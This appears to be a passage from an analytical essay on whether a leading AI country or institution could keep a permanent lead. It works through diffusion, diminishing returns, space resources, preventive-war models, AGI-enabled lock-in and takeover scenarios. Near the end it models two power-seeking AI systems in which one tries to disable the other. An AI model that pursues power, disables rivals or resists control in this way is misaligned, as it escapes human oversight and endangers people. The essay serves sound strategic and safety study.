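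AI could also spread production to other countries. American AI workers would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are abroad. They might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. If the US government banned selling AI labor abroad, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

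The leader can pull away even while followers copy everything, if copying does not speed up along with growth. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to a bicycle race in which two riders are 30 seconds apart. When the road turns downhill, the same 30 seconds becomes a longer distance. In the paper's central case, poorer countries automate work ten years later than the leading economies, although nobody blocks the technology. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe.

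If growth under full automation is 18 percent a year, this delay leaves average income in developing countries at about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. Coefficient Giving points out that if the leader's growth boost is temporary, followers keep growing quickly after the leader slows down, and the difference disappears again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two national AI programmes, with the follower six months behind and copying the leader much as in the earlier diffusion model. At first, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. The leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers half of that distance in the last three months.

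By Gan's equations, the follower has covered about a third of the distance when the leader finishes. It is about five months behind instead of six, but the difference in capability has grown more than tenfold. A follower that could copy nothing would not yet have reached the leader's starting point.

If the leader stopped at the beginning instead, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Without any copying, it would take about 20 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of real programmes. They suggest that blocking diffusion can delay a follower but cannot replace the leader's own continued progress.

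Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. It doubts that the United States would make that effort today, because American companies compete to sell abroad and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making themselves poorer. A group of allies might do it by expanding existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy might also do it.

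The leader needed no such effort in the example of two isolated economies because the example assumed their isolation. When economies trade and copy each other, the leader has to create that isolation, which is a form of holding rivals down even if the leader never attacks anyone.

### Would leaks and spying dwindle?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks blocking diffusion would take much less effort. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he argues that nobody gained such an advantage during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades and an entire economy to steal from. An AI company, he thinks, could keep its ideas to itself for the few months or years that matter. But a project that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them earns less, and may lose to one that sells them.

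When the Forethought essay appeared, Kokotajlo argued to Davidson that once AIs do the research, no human employee knows the important secrets, so rivals have nobody to recruit. It is also easier for the leader to stop its AIs from leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people. And if the leader is progressing a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers who take its products apart still work at human speed, so whatever they reproduce is already obsolete.

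Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought sales and publications account for most diffusion. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying if both sides had AI. Kokotajlo replied that the two sides would not have equally good AI. When the leader's AI speeds up progress a hundredfold, he said, a rival six months behind might not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that this might prevent followers from catching up during the fastest period. He estimated that a six-month lead could then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

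His main remaining objection was that the burst of software progress has to end at some point, and followers would soon afterwards have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still needed many years to multiply, followers could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected software and industry to take off at nearly the same time, so the leader would have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity before followers had comparable AI.

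Much of this disagreement is about how quickly factories can multiply. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and has the best AI to itself for six months, while the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If the leader's capital doubles in a year, its share rises to only 32 percent by the end of the six months. Its share passes half only if doubling takes less than about four months, and reaches 96 percent if doubling takes one month. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do all cognitive work, though it now considers faster growth more plausible once AI has improved further.

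Suppliers could also wait for the leader's monopoly to end. Davidson suggested that if ASML disliked the leader's terms, it might wait six months and deal with a follower. Kokotajlo doubted that this would stop the leader, since superintelligent AI might hire away ASML's staff, buy the company or build its own machines with parts from ASML's own suppliers.

Outgrowing the rest of the world would be even harder for a single company. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country and less likely to sell anything rivals could copy, but its own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

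### From the largest economy to a permanent lead

An enormous economic lead would not by itself give the leader control over nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that a leader cannot test a first strike on its actual target, so even very capable AI would struggle to make success nearly certain.

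A leader that kept outgrowing its rivals might eventually find a defence against nuclear weapons, but its rivals could foresee this. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from outgrowing them, but a nuclear-armed follower that expected to become powerless would have a reason to act before the leader had that defence.

Even Kokotajlo did not expect an economic lead to last by itself. He thought the leader would eventually have to use it to conquer territory, or claim resources in space as Forethought suggests, because the rest of the world would otherwise catch up. Davidson considered sabotage the strongest part of Kokotajlo's case. If the leader could delay everyone else's superintelligent AI by years, suppliers could no longer wait for a second customer, and the leader's factories would have much longer to multiply.

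## Diminishing returns, technological limits and unclaimed resources

Diminishing returns are one reason to expect the rest of the world to catch up eventually, even with a leader that has pulled far ahead. The term can mean that research yields less for the same effort, that growth levels off near a physical limit, or that extra power adds little security. The first two tend to shrink a lead, while the third gives the leader less reason to care if its lead shrinks.

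### Research that gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In every case it examines, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, each doubling of computer chip density, the regular pattern known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

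In a simple version of this idea, a year's work by a given number of researchers always adds the same amount to a technology, so the percentage gain falls as the technology improves. Suppose the leader starts at 10 and the follower at 1, and each adds 1 a year. After ten years they are at 20 and 11, and the leader's advantage has shrunk from 10:1 to about 1.8:1. If the leader employs twice as many researchers, it adds 2 a year and reaches 30, and over time the ratio falls toward 2:1.

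An old head start therefore matters less over time, and the lead depends increasingly on who is doing more research now. This supports premise 4, that a finite margin runs out, but weakens premise 6, because a leader can stay ahead by employing more researchers without holding anyone down. A follower could still catch up by becoming rich enough to hire as many researchers, or by copying results that cost the leader a great deal. If the leader's growing output pays for enough extra research to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, growth accelerates and the lead widens.

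Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the diagnosis. They find that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research spending and that the relationship between firms' patenting and their productivity growth has been fairly steady over four decades, but that the growth remaining after allowing for patents has declined. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a vast supply of artificial researchers could bring back rapid growth if Bloom and colleagues are right, but might not if the obstacle lies outside research.

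For a leader, it matters most whether the obstacle affects both sides equally, because the ratio between them changes only if their growth rates differ. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas because firms can patent smaller ones, so the new findings do not show whether ideas have become harder to find.

### Growth towards a ceiling

A physical limit can erase a lead even if the follower copies nothing and works no harder than the leader did. Suppose a capability grows at almost 50 percent a year while it is small, slows as it gets larger, and can never exceed 100. This produces an S-shaped curve:

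level = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.5t))

where t is the number of years since the leader was halfway to the ceiling. The follower goes through exactly the same stages ten years later.

| Years since the leader was halfway | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.67 | 0.0045 | 147 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.67 | 75 | 49 |
| 5 | 92 | 7.6 | 12 | 85 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 50 | 2 | 49 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 99.3 | 1.01 | 0.66 |

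The time lag is ten years in every row, yet the lead goes from overwhelming to negligible. Most of the fall takes about nine years, during which the ratio drops from 100:1 to 4:1. The gap is misleading here too, because it is widest five years after the halfway point, when the ratio has already fallen more than 90% from its early value.

A fixed delay between leader and follower produces an ever larger ratio while growth accelerates, but almost no lead near a ceiling, where the leader has little left to gain. Ten years after the halfway point, the leader is growing at 0.3 percent a year and the follower at 25 percent. Premise 3, that followers grow faster, then holds for any follower that can reach the same ceiling.

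The leader might get little warning of a limit. At the top of the table, it grows at 49.7 percent a year, compared with 50 percent if there were no ceiling. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in real economic data, so an actor far below a limit cannot count on detecting it from its own growth.

Energy may be one such limit. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humans produce about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase. Growth of 3 percent a year would use up that room in about three centuries, and doubling every year would do so in a little over 13 years. Heat might stop growth on Earth sooner, because fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

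### Extra power that adds little security

In a ratio-form contest with m = 1, a leader ten times as strong as its rival wins 91 percent of the time, one a hundred times as strong wins 99 percent, and one a thousand times as strong wins 99.9 percent. The last tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. Where a rival needs only a fixed amount of strength to do unacceptable harm, extra power may add nothing.

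A leader that expects to fight only once might reasonably stop building its advantage at 10:1, but one that wants to stay ahead forever has to survive every contest. At 10:1, it has an even chance of surviving about seven contests, at 100:1 about 70, and at 1,000:1 nearly 700. Extra power barely improves its chance of surviving any one contest, but the number it can expect to survive rises roughly in proportion to its strength. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason for an ordinary state to stop worrying about relative advantage, but a weaker reason for a singleton.

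Distance might make extra power less useful still. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, considers a laser attack on the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a fleet or habitat that changes course even slightly could be anywhere within an enormous volume of space. A richer attacker could fire more lasers but would still have to guess where to aim.

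Invaders have a different problem, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. They must carry fuel to brake on arrival, and that fuel has to be accelerated at the start of the journey. The fuel needed rises exponentially with speed. If a ship must have a mass of ten tonnes before braking for every tonne that arrives, doubling its speed raises that to a hundred (at speeds well below that of light). An attacker with ten times the resources could therefore send the same invading force only twice as fast.

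If defence is this easy, a weak society could be safe beside a much stronger one, which contradicts premise 1. But the stronger society also could not subdue the weaker one, so it could not become a singleton that included it. The argument for easy defence depends on propulsion and weapons that present-day physicists can describe. It is also stronger for conquest than for destruction, because a projectile meant only to hit its target does not need to brake.

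### Technological maturity

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which nearly every useful technology has been found. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) requires only a limited version, in which a civilisation has found all the technologies that could cause large shifts in power. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, adds that change would slow before maturity, as fewer possible inventions remained.

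Once leader and follower both reach maturity, neither has a better design for a weapon, a factory or a computer. Their relative power then depends mainly on how much energy, material and territory each controls. If the leader in the S-curve example had nine times the follower's resources, and its ceiling were nine times as high, the ratio would settle at 9:1 instead of 1:1.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a precise version of the idea that different societies would arrive at the same technologies. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but general progress eventually makes even a neglected technology easy to develop.

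Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Another might be achievable but never developed, even if research continued. And even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before it is complete. In any of these cases, a leader that happened to find a decisive technology its followers never found could keep a technological lead indefinitely, with no more resources than they had.

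The growing effort that research requires also does not prove that a ceiling exists. Chip density kept doubling even as each doubling took more researchers, and a quantity can keep doubling forever if the effort behind it grows fast enough. Research productivity would fall near a limit too, but the fall does not show how far away the limit is.

Growth could also continue through expansion after technology stopped improving, but this would not necessarily preserve a lead. An actor that spreads outwards at a constant speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. If a follower starts ten years later and has room to spread in the same way, the leader's volume is eight times as large 20 years after the leader started, but only 37 percent larger after 100. Under these conditions, a head start lasts only if the leader occupies the space the follower would have used.

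Even a real technological ceiling might be too distant to help with present decisions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions the common claim that Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar panels orbiting the Sun) and spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light would follow within a few years of automating AI research, and calls for futurists to think harder about what it would take to build them. If technological maturity is centuries away, a leader has to survive all the disruptions before then to benefit from the calm that follows.

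### Taking what nobody owns

Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world describes seizing unclaimed resources as a second route to dominance. Some of these resources are on Earth, such as the high seas, but most are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so harnessing all of the Sun's energy could multiply output a billionfold if there were enough raw materials.

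Suppose faster growth has given the United States 90 percent of world output. When it reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and the other countries catch up, as in the S-curve example. But if it takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it permanently keeps a 9:1 advantage, even after everyone has the same technology.

Russia offers a precedent on a smaller scale. Forethought notes that it grew from a modest regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire by 1900, increasing its territory 50-fold, partly because of its better military technology. That advantage is long gone, but modern Russia remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited. The comparison is limited because most of the territory was already inhabited, and Russia had to conquer the people who lived there. A country could take an asteroid without a war, unless other countries started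 one to prevent it.

Davidson himself doubts that this route could create dominance where none existed. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to take only 60 percent of the new resources, particularly if the others foresaw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. It would then still be 1.5 times as strong as the rest combined. He leaves open the possibility that it could do better if it convinced the others that it would respect their sovereignty, or if arriving first in space gave it an advantage.

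*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that such a reward exists. The solar collectors in a Dyson swarm could power the mining and manufacturing needed to make more collectors. By the essay's estimates, this would multiply their area by about 80 in four years. If the first mover had spent $500 million to begin, a second mover starting four years later would need $40 billion to match it. If the second mover also spent only $500 million, and both then grew at the same percentage rate until they had used all the sunlight, the first mover would end up with almost 99 percent of it. The first mover might also be able to build closer to the Sun and shade its rival's panels.

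The result depends on the rival waiting four years. One commenter objected that actors with self-replicating industry would all be racing to expand and would not give anyone even a one-year head start. If two actors begin on the same day with investments of 60 and 40, they finish with 60 and 40 percent. The essay suggests that a first mover might disguise its work as asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and then only briefly. Another commenter compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith's workshop and doubted that anyone could secretly turn it into the equivalent of a modern battery factory. Davidson commented that there might be so much room for growth on Earth that one actor would win before the contest in space began.

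### An order with fewer disruptions

Even when the division of resources is fixed, a lead is not permanent if wars, revolutions or mistakes can still undo it. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove these dangers. They assume an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and conclude that with AGI it could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

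They identify four things that have brought down past governments. Foreigners intervened, as when Nazi Germany, which its leaders called the "Thousand-Year Reich", lost a war after 12 years. Rulers aged and died, and their successors wanted different things. New technologies spread new values, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. And people rebelled, often with the help of soldiers who were supposed to stop them.

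A world government would face no foreign threats, except perhaps from aliens. AI systems do not age. At technological maturity, no new inventions would upset the order, and AI soldiers loyal to the institution would not join a coup. Some of these changes may matter less than they seem. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

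The institution would also have to stay faithful to its goals. It could store them in many places and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five 0.001 percent. Copying cannot stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest reviving an unchanged original for each important decision. They are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

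With fewer disruptions, a leader that grows only as fast as its rivals would be much less likely to lose its lead. In the earlier random walk, with volatility of 10 percent a year, any finite lead was certain to fall to parity unless the leader grew faster on average. If volatility instead stays at 10 percent for a century and then halves in each century that follows, a leader with 90 percent of all resources has only about a 6 percent chance of ever falling to parity, even if it grows no faster than its rivals. A leader with 60 percent still has a 73 percent chance, so a leader needs a very large share before the disruptions fade if it is to be likely to keep its lead.

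MacAskill thinks such an order could develop gradually, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. If it has a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage, it is more likely than not to complete 13 stages, or about 82,000 years. To last forever, it would have to keep reducing the risk from one stage to the next.

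He also describes a stable order with no single leader. If defence is far easier than attack in every star system, each group can keep whatever it first acquires by arriving early, at auction or under a treaty. One group might permanently hold much more than the others, but the others would also keep their holdings.

Finnveden and colleagues assume dominance at the start, so their argument covers how a leader could keep supremacy but not how it would gain it. MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles. The comparison shows that past change need not continue, but whether history can settle depends on whether the ceiling described in Bostrom's conjecture exists.

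### A temporary restraint or a permanent division

If technological maturity and a settled division of resources can preserve a lead, the leader might need to hold rivals down only until both are in place. Before then, a fast-growing follower could claim much of space for itself. Afterwards, the leader could share all its technology, because followers could not gain more from it than their own energy and materials would support. In the S-curve example, the leader has about nine years to reach that point, as its lead shrinks from 100:1 to 4:1.

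Dividing up unclaimed resources could itself be a way of holding rivals down. A leader that takes empty asteroids leaves everyone else as rich as before, so it has only outpaced them. But if it then keeps rivals out, it limits their growth. A society confined to Earth could become many times richer than any country is today and still have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

How much force this would take depends on what the leader has already claimed. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from escaping to places where they could build up a rival civilisation. It probably wouldn't need to prevent escape once it controlled all reachable resources in space. It might also have to suppress some ideas if exposure to them could change its AI systems' goals, though Finnveden and colleagues consider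 this unlikely.

A protector with modest aims might never claim those resources. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that a defensive AI might answer to a police force, an army or an alliance whose mandate does not include settling space. An aggressive AI without those limits could use space to outgrow it. A protector with no aims beyond Earth might still have to occupy space, or stop everyone else from doing so.

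Countries could instead agree on how to divide unclaimed resources, or postpone dividing them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests restricting the taking of resources in space only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. It also argues that a country leading in AI should commit to sharing power and benefits, because getting 80 percent of a very large total is better than an 80 percent chance of getting all of it and a 20 percent chance of getting nothing.

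The expected amount of pie is the same in both cases, so the argument works only if the last fifth is worth less to the country than the rest. That is plausible if the country wants prosperity, but if it wants supremacy, it also has to consider what its rivals could do with their fifth. At maturity, it would be four times as strong as all of them combined, and it could raise that ratio only by taking something they already owned.

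## From a shrinking lead to holding rivals down

According to premise 6, if a leader's rivals grow faster than it does and no limit to growth is close enough to help, the leader can keep its lead only by holding them down. How harsh this would be depends on whether the leader's safety rests on the ratio of its strength to theirs, on the gap between them, or on keeping rivals below a fixed level of strength at which they become dangerous.

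### How much the leader has to restrain

Suppose a leader with 10 units of output grows at 3 percent a year, and a rival with 1 unit would grow at 5 percent if nobody interfered. To keep the ratio at 10:1, the leader has to limit the rival's growth to 3 percent. With continuous compounding, the rival still becomes 20 times as rich in a century, but it would have become 148 times as rich without the limit. Its people would be 86 percent poorer than they could have been.

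| What the leader wants to preserve | What it has to restrain in the first century | Rival's output after a century |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio of 10:1 | Growth, to 3% from the start | 20 times today's |
| A ratio of at least 4:1 | Growth, to 3% after 46 years | 50 times today's |
| At most a 1% chance of ever falling to parity | Growth, to 2% on average | 7 times today's |
| A gap of at least 9 units | Nothing | 148 times today's |
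| A rival without a certain weapon | The weapon, and wealth only if the rival could quickly turn it into the weapon | Up to 148 times today's |

The limit is stricter when growth varies randomly. With the 10 percent volatility used earlier, the leader must grow one percentage point faster on average to keep the risk of ever falling to parity at 1 percent, so the rival can grow at only 2 percent.

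Under the gap measure, the leader does not need to limit a rival that grows at the same rate. Even if the rival grows at 5 percent, the gap widens for 90 years and does not return to 9 units until year 114. By then the rival produces 97 percent as much as the leader, and the leader could keep the gap at 9 units by limiting the rival's growth to about 3.1 percent.

If the danger lies in one weapon, the rival's wealth matters only because it shortens the time needed to build that weapon. Suppose a forbidden arsenal of these weapons costs half of the rival's present annual output, and the rival could secretly spend a tenth of its output on it each year. Building it would take five years today but only three months once the rival was 20 times as rich. If the leader needs a year to notice and respond, the rival becomes dangerous when it is five times as rich as today, which takes 32 years at 5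 percent growth. If inspectors cut that time to a month, the rival becomes dangerous only when it is 60 times as rich, which takes 82 years. Better inspection can replace limits on growth for a long time, though not forever if the arsenal never becomes more expensive.

### Why a growing rival cannot make a reliable promise

A rival might offer to grow in peace and never use its later strength against the leader. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer such a guarantee to war, but both know it would be worthless once the rival was dominant.

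In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) models this commitment problem with two states that bargain repeatedly over the same benefits. One will soon be stronger, and the most it can offer now is all the benefits for the present period. Later it will demand a share that matches its new strength, and the other state will have to accept or fight at worse odds. If that future is bad enough, the declining state prefers to fight now, even though an enforceable deal would have left both better off.

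Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. Let p₁ be the rival's chance of winning a war today and p₂ its chance after it has grown. Let d be the share of all benefits that a war would destroy, and let δ be how much the leader values benefits after the shift compared with benefits now. In this case, the leader prefers to fight if

(δp₂ − p₁)(1 − d) > d

If the leader values the future as much as the present, δ is 1, and the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than d/(1 − d). That means a rise of more than about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10 percent of the benefits, and more than 25 points if it destroys 20 percent. If war destroys half, no rise is large enough.

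In the ratio form of a contest with m = 1, a leader's fall from 10:1 to parity raises its rival's chance of winning from 9 to 50 percent. A leader that expected this fall would prefer to fight now if war destroyed less than 29 percent of the benefits. If it expected to fall only to 4:1, the threshold would be 10 percent.

The speed of the shift matters because a leader that discounts the future cares less about a distant decline. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise steadily from 20 to 60 percent, war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the leader discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The leader prefers to attack at the start if the rise takes nine years, but never prefers to attack if it takes 20. But an actor that wants to stay ahead forever presumably cares about the far future almost as much as the present, so a slow decline gives it nearly as good a reason to fight as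 a fast one.

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, though it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and so endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to break that promise, because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growing strength made them more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself.

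A rising state can sometimes prevent such a war by limiting its own strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed others to gain some too. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a rival that starts at a tenth of the leader's strength could grow until it was about half as strong as the leader without giving the leader a reason to fight. The rival might therefore agree to stop there, though the leader would still be holding it down.

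Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that explanations of this kind do not account for how such wars end. If a war leaves both sides standing, the rival can start growing again. If the rival grew two percentage points a year faster than the leader, a war that halved the rival's size would gain the leader 35 years. To gain more time, the leader would have to fight again or control the rival's growth after winning.

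Powell describes a second reason for war, the cost of deterring an enemy forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that keeping enough forces to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He thought the country might have to consider starting a war at the best moment available. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms each year. If they spend 10 percent a year on arms, for example, at least one would prefer a war that permanently destroyed 8 percent.

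The same reasoning can lead followers to attack a leader. If the leader's restrictions would cut a rival's chance of winning from 40 to 10 percent, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the rival has a reason to fight before the restrictions take effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that states could take preventive action if they fear another will use AI to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever comes first.

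Uncertainty can add to the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states might therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both expect to win.

### Growing faster or restricting particular technologies

The leader could avoid all this by growing faster. In the example, it would have to raise its growth rate from 3 percent to more than 5 percent and then stay ahead of every later rival. Accelerating growth might keep it ahead for a time, but a leader that pulls away can frighten its rivals into attacking.

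Faster growth also helps little against a nuclear-armed rival. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon describes even North Korea as quite secure against invasion.

A leader might instead stop the spread of a few important technologies and otherwise let its rivals grow. This still holds rivals down, though much more narrowly, and it fails if they can make the same discoveries themselves. In the earlier diffusion model, a follower whose own growth was faster overtook the leader after 59 years with copying and 161 years without it.

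Dangerous technologies are also hard to separate from useful ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses AI systems whose builders have removed the ability to design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Such a system might still speed up ordinary research, and someone could turn the results into weapons. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research and slow growth.

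A narrow prohibition forbids everyone, including the leader, from building a particular weapon or system. Rivals have more reason to accept such a rule than one that binds only them, especially if they and the leader fear the same accident. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the AI race to include shared dangers such as misuse and the spread of AI, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

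States also need to know whether others are obeying. Another essay in the Perry World House collection argues that inspectors could begin with computing hardware, because only a few firms make advanced AI chips and large data centres are easy to see. But inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just from knowing where they are. A country can also control a data centre abroad, and better algorithms let it achieve more with the same chips. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every year, a country limited to 1,000 chips could do in ten years what takes a million chips today.

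The essay also notes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological weapons, though norms against these weapons seem to have slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists. Such a ban can make a leader safer without keeping it supreme, because a major rival may secretly develop the one capability that would end the leader's supremacy.

### Sharing power

A leader could also keep making concessions to a growing rival, as in Powell's earlier model of two states. But a rival that grew from a tenth of the leader's strength to equal strength might expect its share of the benefits to rise from about 9 to 50 percent, and the leader would lose its lead.

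The leader could instead share control of the institution that keeps the peace. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows its inhabitants or their elected representatives to decide its goals. The original leader could lose its dominance within such an institution while the institution remained supreme. A country might accept this if it wanted permanent peace, but it would not if it wanted to stay the strongest.

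Followers would also need to trust the arrangement. Patell and Guest consider a United States that gains a decisive advantage through AI and wants to convince its adversaries that it will not use this advantage to destroy them as independent countries. They identify two obstacles. The United States might become so powerful that the penalties it had accepted earlier would no longer matter to it. Its intentions might also change, because new people could take office or the same people might want more once dominance was within reach.

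They find that the usual ways of making a promise believable work badly here. Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but a dominant state needs a good reputation less. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive leader would gain even more than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack and so would be just as willing to pay.

Patell and Guest also consider more unusual guarantees. The leader could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the leader broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with what the leader could gain by conquest, and the leader might be able to take them back by force. The leader could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but its rivals would have to be sure that it had no other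 weapons hidden.

Weaker promises might still be enough because rivals will not be certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that the leader would then abuse it. The overall risk of abuse is 10 percent. If the leader's assurances halved the 40 percent figure, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent, and the rival might no longer think a preventive war worthwhile.

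It may be easier to agree on sharing before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought notes that some solutions exist only then. If two countries each have an even chance of winning everything, both may prefer a deal that gives the winner 70 percent and the loser 30. Once one has won, the same deal would require it to give up 30 percent for nothing in return.

An early agreement still needs some way to bind the eventual winner. Katzke and Futerman discuss conditional commitments, in which one country promises to cooperate if the other does. They argue that no realistic commitment would outweigh the incentives to break it if a state thought its survival was at stake.

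### Relying on defence

If attack is difficult enough, the leader can let others overtake it without fearing conquest. In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by taking a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is poorer.

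AI would overturn this only if it allowed a country to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly every one launched. Fearon doubts that either is likely. Thousands of things would have to go right in a disarming attack, and the defender could use decoys to make it harder. A country facing much better missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

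Defence also requires preparing for weapons that don't yet exist. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military capabilities. It presents this as an alternative both to winning the race to advanced AI and to slowing it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and reassurance, over threats of preventive war.

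Defence can preserve the leader's independence. But as in the earlier model of a ground invasion, it can also leave a protector unable to defeat a rival that attacks a third country. The protector could help all the other countries defend themselves, but it would then find it harder to punish any of them for breaking the peace.

### Using a lead only once

A leader may need its advantage only long enough to take one decisive step. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two power-seeking AI systems. The leader tries to disable the follower, which tries to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

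attack time < lag + defence time

where attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out the attack, lag is how far behind the follower is, and defence time is how long the follower needs to protect itself. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes ten, the leader succeeds if it is more than 20 days ahead. A lead that is about to disappear can therefore still be decisive.

The follower can attack too, but it succeeds against a leader that defends itself only if its lag plus its attack time is less than the leader's defence time. With the same 30-day attack and ten-day defence, the follower could never succeed, however small its lag.

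The leader may decide not to attack if failure would leave it worse off. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving the follower alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 20. It then gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If a failed attack left it no worse off, it would gain from attacking whenever it had any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the loss of trade could serve as a penalty. A richer follower may have more to trade, which gives the leader a reason to leave it alone.

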